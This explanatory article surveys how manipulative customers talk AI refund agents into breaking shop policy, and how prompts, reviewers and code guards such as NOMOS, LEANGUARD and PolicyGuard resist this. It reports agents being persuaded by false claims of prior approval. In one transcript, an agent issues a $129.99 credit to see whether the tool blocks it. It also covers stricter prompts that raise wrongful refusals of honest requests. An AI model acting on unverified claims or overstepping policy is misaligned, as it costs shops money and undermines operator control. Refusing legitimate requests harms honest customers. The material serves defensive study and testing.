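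For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. For the $240 request, that would include:

- the amount, the gift card and the email address;
- the purchase date and the rule that the refund would break;
- when the customer added the new card and address;
- the result of searching the log of exceptions;
- any earlier refusals for the same order.

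*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, recommends that agents turn raw logs into evidence people can read easily. It also warns that escalation has to preserve the reviewer's independent judgment. These aims conflict if the customer has misled the agent that writes the summary. Ordinary code should fill in the facts above from the shop's records, and the reviewer should see them before the agent's account of the conversation.

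Review delays can also grow quickly as the reviewer gets busier. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and variable review times, the average wait is sρ / (1 − ρ), where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes five minutes and six requests arrive per hour, the average wait is five minutes. At ten requests per hour, it is 25 minutes, and at eleven it is 55. At twelve, the queue keeps growing. A slightly stricter approval rule could therefore cause long delays during the busy weeks after Christmas.

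An overloaded reviewer may start approving requests without reading them properly. In the earlier example, 49 of the 55 refunds that the check stopped were honest. A reviewer who approved all 55 would be right 89% of the time but would let the six forbidden ones through. The shop could detect this by occasionally adding test requests with known answers to the queue. It can also shorten the queue by using code to decide every case where the records are sufficient.

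Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* have people review low-confidence answers and a random sample of high-confidence ones. A shop could also have people review a random sample of refunds that went through without approval, since a refund obtained by lying would otherwise look like any other completed request.

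## The policy written into the agent's instructions

Most refunds never reach a reviewer. For those, the first safeguard against a dishonest customer is the policy that the company writes into the agent's instructions. This layer needs no extra software and prevents many violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that in conversations that invited a violation, an agent without the policy broke it over 98% of the time, while an agent with the policy still broke it 13% to 15% of the time. The agent with the policy also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

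### How the policy reaches the model

Each time the agent has to respond, the application sends the language model one long text containing the company's policy, the customer's messages, the agent's earlier replies and the tool results, with markers showing where each part came from. The model generates its next reply or tool call from all of it. It gives a rule such as "Refunds within 30 days" more weight than a customer's claim that "an earlier agent approved it" only to the extent that it has been trained to.

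A short policy can stay in the prompt throughout the conversation. If it is too long for that, the agent has to search for the relevant rule and may not find it. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested banking agents against simulated fraudsters. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 64.5% of the attempts when its search tool returned the right policy documents, but only 51.0% when it had to find them among 698. These are preliminary results from single runs, but the size of the drop gives a shop good reason to keep its refund rules in the prompt and leave only the rest to search.

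The order of the rules matters too. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and used code to check which one each model followed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. If the shop's prompt gives the 30-day limit near the top and a holiday extension to 60 days much further down, the agent may overlook the extension, so the shop should include the extension in the same rule as the limit. The agent probably wouldn't point out the conflict, since at most 3% of replies in the study mentioned one.

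### Stating whose instructions come first

A company can also tell the agent that its own instructions take priority over the customer's. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy. In the usual version, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool results. Some developers also train their models to follow it. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a model may miss the relevant instruction, give priority to the wrong one, or settle on the right one and then not act on it.

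Putting the policy in the system message doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Laddha and colleagues placed one instruction in the system message and a conflicting one in a later message. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, followed the system message in only 6% of these conflicts, and the newer Qwen3.5-27B followed it in 42%. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company trained to give system messages priority, followed it most of the time when they acted at all.

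Putting the policy in the system message sometimes seemed to reduce compliance. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a place to save a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when a user message contained the same text labelled as policy, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

Spelling out the ranking didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers numbered the instructions and told the models that lower numbers took priority, no model followed the ranking in at least 95% of its replies, even with only two levels. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier tests in which stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little, and others in which models responded more to signs of social authority than to the official ranking.

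These experiments used short, artificial conflicts, such as two incompatible formats for the same file, and nobody tried to persuade the model. They also left out the largest commercial models. A company choosing a model should therefore run a similar test with its own policy.

The hierarchy wouldn't settle the $240 request even if the agent obeyed it perfectly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines the hierarchy as a way to decide between conflicting instructions, and the claimed approval isn't an instruction. If the policy allows approved exceptions, an agent that accepts the claim can issue the refund while trying to follow the company's instructions. The policy can prevent this by defining its terms, for example by stating that an approval exists only if the log of exceptions has a matching entry.

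### CRAFT and τ-break

CRAFT, IBM's simulated dishonest customer, has access to the policy and withholds inconvenient facts. One part of the system analyzes the rules and plans an approach, and another talks to the agent and adapts to its replies. This test is demanding but fair for refunds, since shops usually publish their refund terms. Customers who haven't read the terms can often learn them from the agent, which tends to explain its refusals.

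Nakash and colleagues also built τ-break, a set of 20 airline and 30 retail cases based on τ-bench, and ran each case four times. With GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer, CRAFT had a 70.0% success rate in the airline cases, compared with 42.5% for plain requests and 35.0% for a generic jailbreak text.

In the retail cases, the wording of the authentication rule can itself be the weakness. The τ-bench shop accepts a name and postcode as identification, and both are printed on the label of any parcel. An agent can follow that rule exactly and still help an impostor. Reminders or an order of priority wouldn't prevent this, because the agent isn't breaking the policy. The shop needs a stricter rule, and preferably a login.

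A customer can also close the chat and start again, which is why pass@k matters here. To estimate it, a tester runs a case n times and counts the c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, all failed. If two of four attack runs on a case succeed, only one of the six possible pairs contains both failures. So pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, although pass@1 is 50%. The benchmark then averages pass@k over cases.

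Nakash and colleagues tried three defences that changed only the agent's prompt, using reminders of the policy and a stated order of priority. They gave some protection, but attack success was above 80% by the fourth try with each of them.

A defence can offer partial protection and still have a failure rate that high. Suppose it cuts the success rate of one attempt from 70% to 35%. If attempts are independent, a customer who tries four times still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%. To keep the four-attempt rate below 10%, the shop would need a single-attempt rate below about 2.6%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some requests are much easier to defend against than others. But a defence that does well in a single run can offer almost no protection against a customer who keeps trying, unless the shop limits retries or carries refusals over to the next chat.

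GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. Newer models still have the weakness, though. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that models from 2025 and 2026 made a forbidden call in 6% to 23% of the manipulative conversations in TACT-Bench. The four banking agents that Pai and Xian supplied with the right documents withstood only 49.5% to 64.5% of 107 fraud attempts.

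### What reminders can and cannot fix

A reminder repeats some or all of the policy later in the conversation, closer to the point where the agent has to decide. When Laddha and colleagues put conflicting lines in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models followed the later one 69% to 89% of the time. A rule repeated after the customer's latest message could therefore carry more weight than the same rule at the top of a long chat.

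The benefit disappeared with newer models and actual manipulation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran conversations in which the customer completed an honest request and then began an unrelated attack. They repeated the test for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, this time sending the agent the complete policy again just before the attack. The attack-induced failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it, and 89% of conversations ended the same way in both versions.

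One of their transcripts, from the scenario with the $129.99 speaker, suggests why. The agent stated the rule correctly and refused store credit twice. The customer then questioned whether the agent's copy of the account record was complete, and the agent issued the credit to see whether the software would reject it. The software had no such check, so the credit went out, and the agent took this as proof that the approval had existed.

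This agent remembered the policy and made the right decision, but then abandoned it because it wrongly assumed that the refund tool would enforce the rule. Stating in the policy that the tool doesn't check eligibility, and that a successful call doesn't mean the refund is allowed, would address this mistake better than repeating the rule. In the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected eight different arguments over fifteen customer messages, then completed the return to a gift card already on the account. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the policy's wording.

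Making the policy sterner has a different drawback. An agent that refuses more forbidden requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects by giving 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. They calculated

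d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two groups better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts for all 13 models. Changes in d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer, were smaller and less consistent. Clearer instructions also made models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve their judgment.

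For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of these results, switching from the answering prompt to the refusing prompt raises correct refusals from 74% to 82% and wrong refusals from 4% to 7%. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund requests, 20 of them forbidden, the agent would refuse one or two more forbidden requests and about 26 more honest ones. A shop might get better results, because the experiment used general safety questions and a refund policy gives an agent firmer criteria than "refuse requests that may enable harm". The shop should measure how many honest requests the agent refuses before and after every change to the prompt, as it would when changing a classifier's threshold.

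### Profit-seeking customers in ten service domains

Zhang's December 2025 benchmark of profit-seeking customers shows how much an agent may concede when its prompt mentions a policy but doesn't include it. The airline agent's instructions told it to follow "all airline policies" and to offer goodwill only within certain caps, but gave neither the policies nor the caps. They also told it to be agreeable and to keep each message under three sentences. Other agents had similar prompts.

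Zhang sent the benchmark's 100 messages, ten per domain, to five models. The messages succeeded against airline support agents about 56% of the time and against hotel front desk agents 28% of the time. The rate was 13% to 17% for bank, car dealer and electronics store agents, and 2% to 6% in the safest domains, which included a healthcare portal and a second-hand marketplace.

The airline result rests on only ten different messages, so a few very effective ones could account for much of it. The agents' prompts also differed. For example, the online store's agent was explicitly told not to create discounts or override policy, and the airline's agent wasn't. The results therefore don't show that airlines are inherently ten times as exposed as marketplaces.

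To compare the models, Zhang fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between domains and between the two judges:

| Model | Adjusted success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9% to 31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1% to 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2% to 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7% to 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9% to 10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so upgrading to a newer model doesn't necessarily make it harder for users to argue an agent out of its policy. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats two judges' scores for the same reply as independent evidence.

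The messages fell into five families. Requests broken into harmless-looking parts worked best, at 26%, and open attempts to cancel the agent's instructions worked worst, at 10%. The ranking was similar under both judges. None of the messages depended on a long, believable story about an order, so the benchmark provides little evidence about customers like the one with the $240 request.

### What model judges and first replies miss

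This benchmark defines a successful attack broadly. Two models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and any score of 4 or more counted as a success. A reply could get a 4 if the agent agreed to a request but admitted that it lacked the authority or access to carry it out. Such a reply is bad service and may start a dispute, but no money has moved. The 56% for airlines therefore includes both promises the agent couldn't keep and full compliance, so a company can't calculate an expected loss from it.

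The judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also two of the five models tested. Zhang's adjustment corrects for one judge being stricter than the other overall, but not for a judge being lenient towards its own replies. The judges agreed closely on which families worked best, though both could be wrong. Zhang recommends checking such scores against a sample graded by people.

Judge models can have the same weakness they are supposed to detect. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested them on comparing replies when the system prompt and the user's request conflict. The judges often chose the reply that satisfied the user but broke the system prompt, and most did significantly worse than random guessing on one group of these conflicts.

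A judge that reads only the conversation can also miss the violation. In the store credit case, the agent stated the policy correctly in every refusal, then reported in its final message that an approval existed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues note that a judge without access to the tool calls would have passed this agent, even though it had just given away $129.99. Pai and Xian acknowledge the same risk in their preliminary results, where a model graded the transcripts and no code checked the account changes.

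Looking only at the first reply can bias the result in either direction. An agent that promises a refund may then look up the purchase date and withdraw the offer, so the benchmark can overstate the damage. An agent that refuses at first may give in to the customer's fourth argument, which the benchmark would not record. CRAFT's full conversations avoid this problem but depend on a simulated customer, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that such customers are unreliable stand-ins for people.

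A shop that wants to know how well its written policy withstands manipulation should give a test agent the real policy and working copies of its tools, run each manipulative conversation to its end, and repeat it several times. It should then count the forbidden changes in the database. A judge model is still useful for checking the agent's promises, which the database doesn't record.

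## Fixed rules in front of refund and account actions

Ordinary code that runs as an action check between the agent and the payment system can stop many forbidden changes before they reach the database.

### The rule for the $240 request

In pseudocode, the invented shop's refund rule, including exceptions recorded in its log, looks like this:

```
check_refund(call, customer):    # customer comes from the login
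    order  = find_order(call.order_id)
    repaid = refunds already paid or pending on this order

    require order.owner == customer
    require call.amount > 0
    require repaid + call.amount <= order.amount_paid

    if the log has an unused exception for this order,
       amount and destination:
        allow

    require today - order.purchase_date <= 30 days
    require repaid + call.amount <= 300
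    require call.destination == order.payment_method
    allow

# if a "require" is false or can't be evaluated: block, name the rule
```

The customer requesting the $240 refund owns the order and has had no refund on it, so the request meets the ownership and amount conditions. The log has no entry for the claimed approval. The order is 45 days old, past the 30-day limit, so the code blocks the call. The call would fail even with a 60-day window, because the refund would go to a new gift card, which isn't the payment method on the order.

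This function doesn't take the customer's messages as input, so they can't change its decision on a given call. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026), a paper on agents that control devices such as door locks, calls this property "claim independence".

A customer can still influence which call the agent proposes. If the agent names a different order, that order has to meet the same conditions. But if the shop also has a goodwill-credit tool with no check of its own, the customer may get the $240 through that tool. The agent also must not be able to write to the log of exceptions, because a customer could persuade it to enter the missing approval.

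The code lists what must be true before a call can run, rather than what must be false. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) explains that when a fact is missing, a rule that requires it blocks the call, but a rule that forbids its opposite lets the call through. The code should therefore block a refund if the order has no purchase date.

Pending refunds count towards the total so that a retry can't pay the customer twice. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by recording each approved call before it runs and keeping the record if the outcome is unknown.

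### ToolGuard turns a policy into code

A shop with a few rules can write them by hand. For longer policies, a language model can translate much of the text into rules before the agent goes live. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that works in two stages.

In the mapping stage, a model lists the rules that apply to each tool, along with the policy sentences they come from. It splits compound rules into single conditions and sets aside any that can't be checked with the available data. It also writes examples of calls that follow each rule and calls that break it. An expert can then review the list in an interface that shows which policy sentences still have no rule.

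In the coding stage, a model turns the examples into tests and writes one function per rule. For example, a test of seat availability pairs a made-up response showing two free seats with a proposed booking for three passengers. The system returns failed tests to the model, which revises the function until all tests pass or the attempts run out. When the agent later proposes a call, every function for that tool has to approve it. The functions can use the call's details, the chat history and any tool that only reads data.

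The translation left many errors. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests of their own for the airline's six state-changing tools. Code written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of these tests when people did the mapping and 75% when GPT-4o did it. More failures involved legitimate calls than forbidden ones, mainly because the code crashed before approving the legitimate calls.

Leaving a rule out of the code entirely is a more dangerous error. GPT-4o found only 77% of the relevant policy passages, and its mapping got worse when the researchers added unrelated policies. If the mapping omits the rule about where refunds go, no function checks the destination and no generated test fails.

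ToolGuard still improved the agent. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, Zwerdling and colleagues report that it raised pass^1 from 45.0% to 68.5% and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the whole policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 27.3%. ToolGuard can't help when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, because the agent makes no call for it to check.

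### NOMOS checks the rules before using them

In NOMOS, the model picks conditions from a fixed list, such as "the order has not been delivered", and names the tools that each condition should block. This gives the model less freedom than writing code. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts. People have to prepare the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them.

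Ordinary code also checks every candidate rule before the rule can block anything. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the 79 candidates for the τ²-bench airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. One shop rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two lookup tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. One airline rule required the customer's approval before the agent could even look up a flight.

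In a separate run with all these checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks are still needed even with a better translator.

A rule can also be well formed but wrong. The telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests *while a bill is overdue*, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by applying the rule to conversations recorded without a guard. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

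A shop can also test a new rule by replaying past refunds that its staff approved. If the rule would have blocked most of them, it is probably wrong. But this test won't reveal a missing rule, so the shop also needs examples that the code must block.

With the finished rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Each decision took about three microseconds. The change in the shop's task success, from 52.4% to 50.2%, was not statistically significant.

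Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two policy clauses that the compiled rules didn't contain. One of those clauses limits where a refund can go, so NOMOS would have had no rule against the new gift card in the $240 request. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for grading also lacked both clauses, so their original violation rate for the guarded shop, 3.3%, was too low. An audit of individual calls revealed the omission. A shop should check its rules against the policy sentence by sentence, because a low violation rate can mean that the grading rules omit the same clauses.

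### LEANGUARD proves that the checker follows its rules

LEANGUARD states the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A call runs only if

(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no error occurred).

A permit might allow use of the refund tool in general, and requirements would then check ownership, dates and destination. Rules can also require that an event happened just before the call or at any earlier point, or that a condition has held since a particular event. For example, a rule can require the agent to have read an order before changing it.

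Sankar and colleagues proved that the checker's verdict always matches the formal meaning of the rules. This rules out bugs in how the checker combines conditions. It doesn't show that the rules match the company's written policy, that the records are correct or that every payment goes through the checker. A model drafted the 45 rules for the three τ²-bench domains, and people corrected them. The proof would still hold if someone had entered 300 days in a rule instead of the policy's 30.

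The team ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls before they ran, across two sets of 1,390 conversations.

The 1,702 figure overstates the damage LEANGUARD prevented. It includes repeated attempts, 534 calls to tools the agent didn't have, and 72 failures from how the software handled decimal places in prices. Another 298 calls came before a necessary step, such as identifying the customer. Only 153 were for actions the policy ruled out altogether. The 33 calls are a better guide to the harm, but they are a minimum because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented when no guard was in place.

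After a block, the agent received either a bare denial or feedback that named the broken rule and suggested what to do. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Domain | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

Overall, the loss is statistically significant with a bare denial but not with feedback. The average understates the loss for a shop, because nearly all of the loss is in the shop domain. One model lost 11.9 points in that domain over four runs of the official test tasks. Part of the loss may come from a rule that allowed each order only one modification, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy.

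Feedback makes agents less likely to repeat a blocked call. It also raised the share of denied actions that the agent later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%, though most denials could not be resolved quickly.

After the test, Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make a blocked call acceptable. They found such a change for 88 of 252 calls with incorrect details, and 64 of those changes sent a refund to the original payment method. A shop could have the agent offer this change to the customer, but the agent shouldn't make it silently. Changing the refund destination wouldn't make the $240 request acceptable, because that request is also too late.

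A strict checker can stop most attacks but also make an agent much less useful. In DTap, a separate set of tests with manipulated agents, LEANGUARD reduced successful direct attacks in customer service from 72.4% to 7.2%. But the agents in that test had no permission to change anything, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 71.1% to 29.0%.

### Identity and changes of contact details

The refund rule compares the order's owner with the customer, so it depends on knowing who the customer is. The NOMOS rule for the τ²-bench shop keeps the benchmark's weak identity test, so an impostor who passes that test also passes any ownership check. The customer's identity should come from a login that the agent can't alter.

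Changing an email address or phone number needs stronger proof of identity, because whoever controls the new one may be able to reset the password. The shop can send a one-time code to the old address and make the change only after the customer enters it. LEANGUARD's rules for sensitive actions in DTap are a useful model. Each confirmation works once, expires after ten minutes and covers one exact action, so a code for changing a phone number can't authorise a gift card.

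Companies that concentrate on refunds can easily overlook account changes. The compiled NOMOS rules required confirmation for changes to orders but not for changes to the customer's own address, which led to nine of the 40 remaining violations in the shop.

If the policy allows refunds to any saved payout destination, such as a gift card, a dishonest customer can save a new one and then ask for the refund. The check should compare the date the customer added the destination with the date of purchase, and hold payouts to new destinations for a few days after any change of contact details.

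Yu and colleagues saw a related weakness in a simulated bank, where hidden instructions told the agent to send money. NOMOS reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. But in 8 of 288 conversations, the agent still sent a payment the attacker had requested, because the rule allowed payments to recipients already in the account's history.

### Limits per customer over time

A $300 refund limit per order does not stop a customer from claiming $15 on each of 100 orders. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes how every step in a process can pass its own check while the process as a whole breaks the policy. The paper calls one form of this problem a "Cumulative Sum Violation".

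To prevent it, the code adds up the customer's earlier refunds. If a is the new amount and r₁, r₂, … are refunds paid or pending in the last 90 days, the rule is

a + r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ L,

where L is the limit for that period. The 90 days should end at the moment of the request. With calendar quarters, a customer could claim the full limit on 31 March and again on 1 April.

A limit on the number of refunds catches small claims sooner. The man in Hunan who used faked fruit photos to claim refunds resold the undamaged fruit, according to 肖. A limit of ten refunds would have held him to roughly 1,600 yuan, if he had made all the claims within the period and from one account.

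A refund limit of L per account still lets someone with m accounts take up to mL, and organised groups use more than one account. *AI造假骗单坑哭无数商家* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news report on a warning from the messaging service WeChat, describes groups that register accounts in batches, produce false evidence and file claims together.

The shop therefore also needs a limit on its total refunds. *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a hypothetical attack in which bots start 10,000 returns within an hour. At $15 each, those refunds would cost $150,000 without exceeding the limit for any single customer. A cap of $5,000 an hour on automatic refunds would contain the loss. Once the shop reaches the cap, it should hold further refunds for a person to review, because the requests might come from hundreds of honest customers who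 received a faulty batch of goods.

### Evidence that something was lost or damaged

For a return, the best evidence is that the goods came back. In another Palo Alto Networks scenario, an agent accepts a false tracking number and refunds a return that the delivery company never scanned. The code should check with the delivery company that the parcel has been scanned, and link the tracking number to the order so that the customer can't use it twice. A scan doesn't show what is in the box, so the rule should hold refunds for expensive goods until the warehouse has inspected them.

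Claims for damaged goods that the customer keeps are much harder to check. The Chinese report describes a buyer who got an automatic refund from the platform after saying that a delivery of durian had spoiled. The suspicious seller made a round trip of more than 1,600 kilometres and found the packaging with the fruit eaten. The police detained the buyer for seven days. In another case, someone claimed a refund with an AI-made video of dead crabs.

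A photo check in front of the refund tool can confirm that the customer uploaded a picture, but not that the picture is genuine. A shop can reasonably pay small damage claims automatically within the customer's running limit, and ask for a return or a person's decision on claims that exceed it. It should also keep the original image file. A lawyer quoted by 肖 says platforms often compress uploaded images, which can destroy information a seller would need to prove a forgery.

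Customers can fake evidence of an approval too. The report on WeChat's warning mentions forged chat records used to claim compensation. If the customer with the $240 request sends a screenshot of the claimed approval, the code should still accept only an approval recorded in the shop's own log.

### Rules with exceptions

Code applies a rule literally, so if the rule omits an exception, the code refuses requests that the policy allows. The airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change the cabin. NOMOS turned this into a ban on every use of the modification tool for such bookings. In one sample of refused calls, this rule had blocked 15, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. Some broke other parts of the policy, but at least four were legitimate. The hand-written grading rule contained the same mistake and counted the refusals as correct.

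If the shop extended its 30-day refund limit to 60 days for Christmas presents but updated only the agent's instructions, the agent would promise refunds that the code then blocked. The shop should change the policy text and the code together, and test both sides of every rule: day 30 and day 31, $300 and $300.01, an exception for the order being refunded and one for a different order.

Some exceptions depend on judgment, such as a refund for a customer who was in hospital when the deadline passed. Writing "unless there is a good reason" into the code would require someone or something to decide what counts as a good reason. It is better for a member of staff to decide and record an exception for one order, amount and destination, so that the code only has to check the record.

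### "The customer confirmed"

Many policies require the customer to agree before the agent makes a change. Order records don't contain this agreement, and searching the chat for "yes" is unreliable, since a customer might write "yes, but to my other card". *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises an earlier rule-based system for relying on keyword lists, which it calls "brittle to paraphrase".

It is also unclear what one "yes" covers. If a customer agrees to change an item and a delivery address, the agent may need two tool calls. NOMOS requires a new confirmation for each call, including a retry after a technical error. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the unguarded airline agent's changes were violations under this rule, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" could cover everything the agent had just listed. The company has to choose which rule it wants, because its programmers can't tell from the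 word "confirm".

The most reliable solution is to have the customer confirm outside the chat. The shop's app shows the amount and destination, and the customer presses a button to approve. The software then stores an approval for that exact change, which the action check can look up like any other record. LEANGUARD assumes a screen of this kind, but its tests used a language model to simulate one. The model made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's limit on the payment. The paper's proof doesn't cover this step.

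A button isn't available on every channel, and it can't settle conditions such as whether the customer gave an acceptable reason for cancelling. *Think Before You Act* (2026) checks such conditions with a reviewing model and a fixed rule. Before the agent goes live, a model turns the policy into specific questions, a rule and code for each state-changing tool. When the agent proposes a call, the code fills in the call's details and the reviewing model answers the questions, with instructions to prefer tool results to the customer's claims. The fixed rule then combines the answers. The shop doesn't need the reviewing model for the $240 request, because the purchase date decides it.

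## Models that judge an action before it runs

Code can compare a refund with an order record, but it can't easily determine whether the customer agreed to the refund. A second language model can judge this by reading the conversation. PolicyGuard, built at the South Korean university KAIST by the researchers who later made PolicyGuide, uses such a model to check actions before they run.

### How PolicyGuard checks a call

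Before the agent goes live, a language model writes a checklist for each state-changing tool. The checklist contains fixed limits from the policy and the steps the agent must complete before it calls the tool. Some steps are lookups, such as fetching the order, and others happen in the conversation, such as listing the details and getting the customer's agreement. Another model call then compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them.

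When the agent proposes a tool call, PolicyGuard works as follows:

1. If the call only reads data, it runs without a check. If it changes something, the software holds it and sends it to the verifier, a language model separate from the agent.
2. The verifier receives the proposed call, the full policy, the checklist for that tool and the whole conversation, including earlier tool results.
3. It marks each requirement on the checklist as met or not met. Its instructions tell it to rely on facts that a tool result confirms, not on what the customer claims.
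4. It passes or blocks the call. An unmet requirement doesn't force a block if the full policy doesn't demand it in this case.
5. After a block, the software discards the call and gives the agent a remediation message of one to three sentences, saying what is wrong and what to do next.

Suppose the refund agent accepts the customer's claims on day 45 and proposes the $240 refund to the new gift card. The verifier has the order record, which includes the purchase date and original payment method, so it should mark both conditions as not met. The claim that an earlier agent approved the refund is not a tool result, so it can't establish an exception.

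If the remediation message mentions only the gift card, the agent may offer to refund the original card instead, which the date also rules out. A better message would tell the agent to refuse the refund unless it finds an entry in the exceptions log, and to offer a transfer to a person if the customer disagrees. The message should also be safe for customers to see, because the agent may repeat it to someone looking for a way around the rule.

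PolicyGuard checks only tool calls, so an agent can still promise a refund in its reply.

### Why the call alone may not be enough

A customer returns a $60 jacket on day 10. The agent lists the details and asks whether to refund the original card. The customer might say yes or ask for an exchange instead. If the agent issues the refund either way, it makes the same tool call. A guard that receives only the call has to give the same verdict both times, so it must be wrong in one case.

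*PolicyGuard* turns this argument into a formula. Let H be the conversation and earlier tool results, A the proposed call, and p the probability that the call follows the policy, given both H and A. A guard that sees only A has to estimate p without knowing H. The smallest average squared error it can achieve is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)],

where E is the average over all cases. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the guard read everything. The second is the price of not reading the history. It measures how much p varies between conversations that lead to the same call.

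Suppose half of a set of identical calls follow a yes and half follow a no, and the conversation always settles whether a call should run. Then p is 1 for half of the calls and 0 for the rest, so the first term is zero. The second term is ½ × (1 − ½)² + ½ × (0 − ½)² = 0.25. The guard's best estimate is 0.5 for every call, which is off by 0.5 each time. If 90% of the calls followed a yes, the excess error would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the guard still couldn't identify which 10% to stop.

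The formula doesn't guarantee that a model will judge correctly, even when it has the whole conversation. It also doesn't rule out using code, which can look up a confirmation the customer gave by pressing a button.

To estimate how often the problem arises, the KAIST researchers divided the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements. They found that 29 (67%) depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. By their labels, 10 of those 29 need only a lookup, which code can do without a model, so the 67% figure overstates the need for one. The other 19, or 44% of all the requirements, depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said.

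### Results on airline tasks

The researchers ran 50 airline tasks four times each. The agent should refuse in 24 of them and make a change in the other 26. The verifier was always the same model as the agent, so a strong verifier couldn't make up for a weak agent. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks the agent got right in all four runs.

| Agent and verifier | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
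|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard raised the three agents' scores by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points, mostly by improving refusals. Without it, the agents refused correctly in every run on 18, 23 and 18 of the 24 refusal tasks. With it, all three did so on all 24. On the tasks that needed a change, Sonnet improved from 13 tasks to 15, and the other two agents stayed at 5 and 6. Pooled over the three models, the overall gain and the gain in refusals are statistically significant, but the difference on tasks that needed a change is not. In the shop and telecom domains, where the researchers tested only GPT-5.4, pass^4 rose by about one point.

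ToolGuard, designed by Zwerdling and colleagues, compiles a policy into code. It helped GPT-5.4 but made the other two agents less reliable. It blocked 71% to 79% of the changes agents proposed, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Of the 26 tasks that needed a change, Sonnet completed 13 without a guard and 5 with ToolGuard. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their PolicyGuide paper that ToolGuard can use the conversation, but the ToolGuard code in this comparison didn't receive it. With the conversation, ToolGuard might have blocked fewer legitimate changes.

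PolicyGuard's high block rate is not a false alarm rate. A guardrail should block an agent that tries to change a booking before the customer has agreed, even if the same change would be allowed a minute later. The researchers labelled calls by the type of task, so their figures can't separate these premature calls from calls that were already valid.

### What the verifier needs to read

A further test shows how much the verifier depends on the conversation. The researchers used a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist and hid the messages between customer and agent, leaving only tool calls and their results. Of the 104 runs that needed a change, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26% with the messages and none without them.

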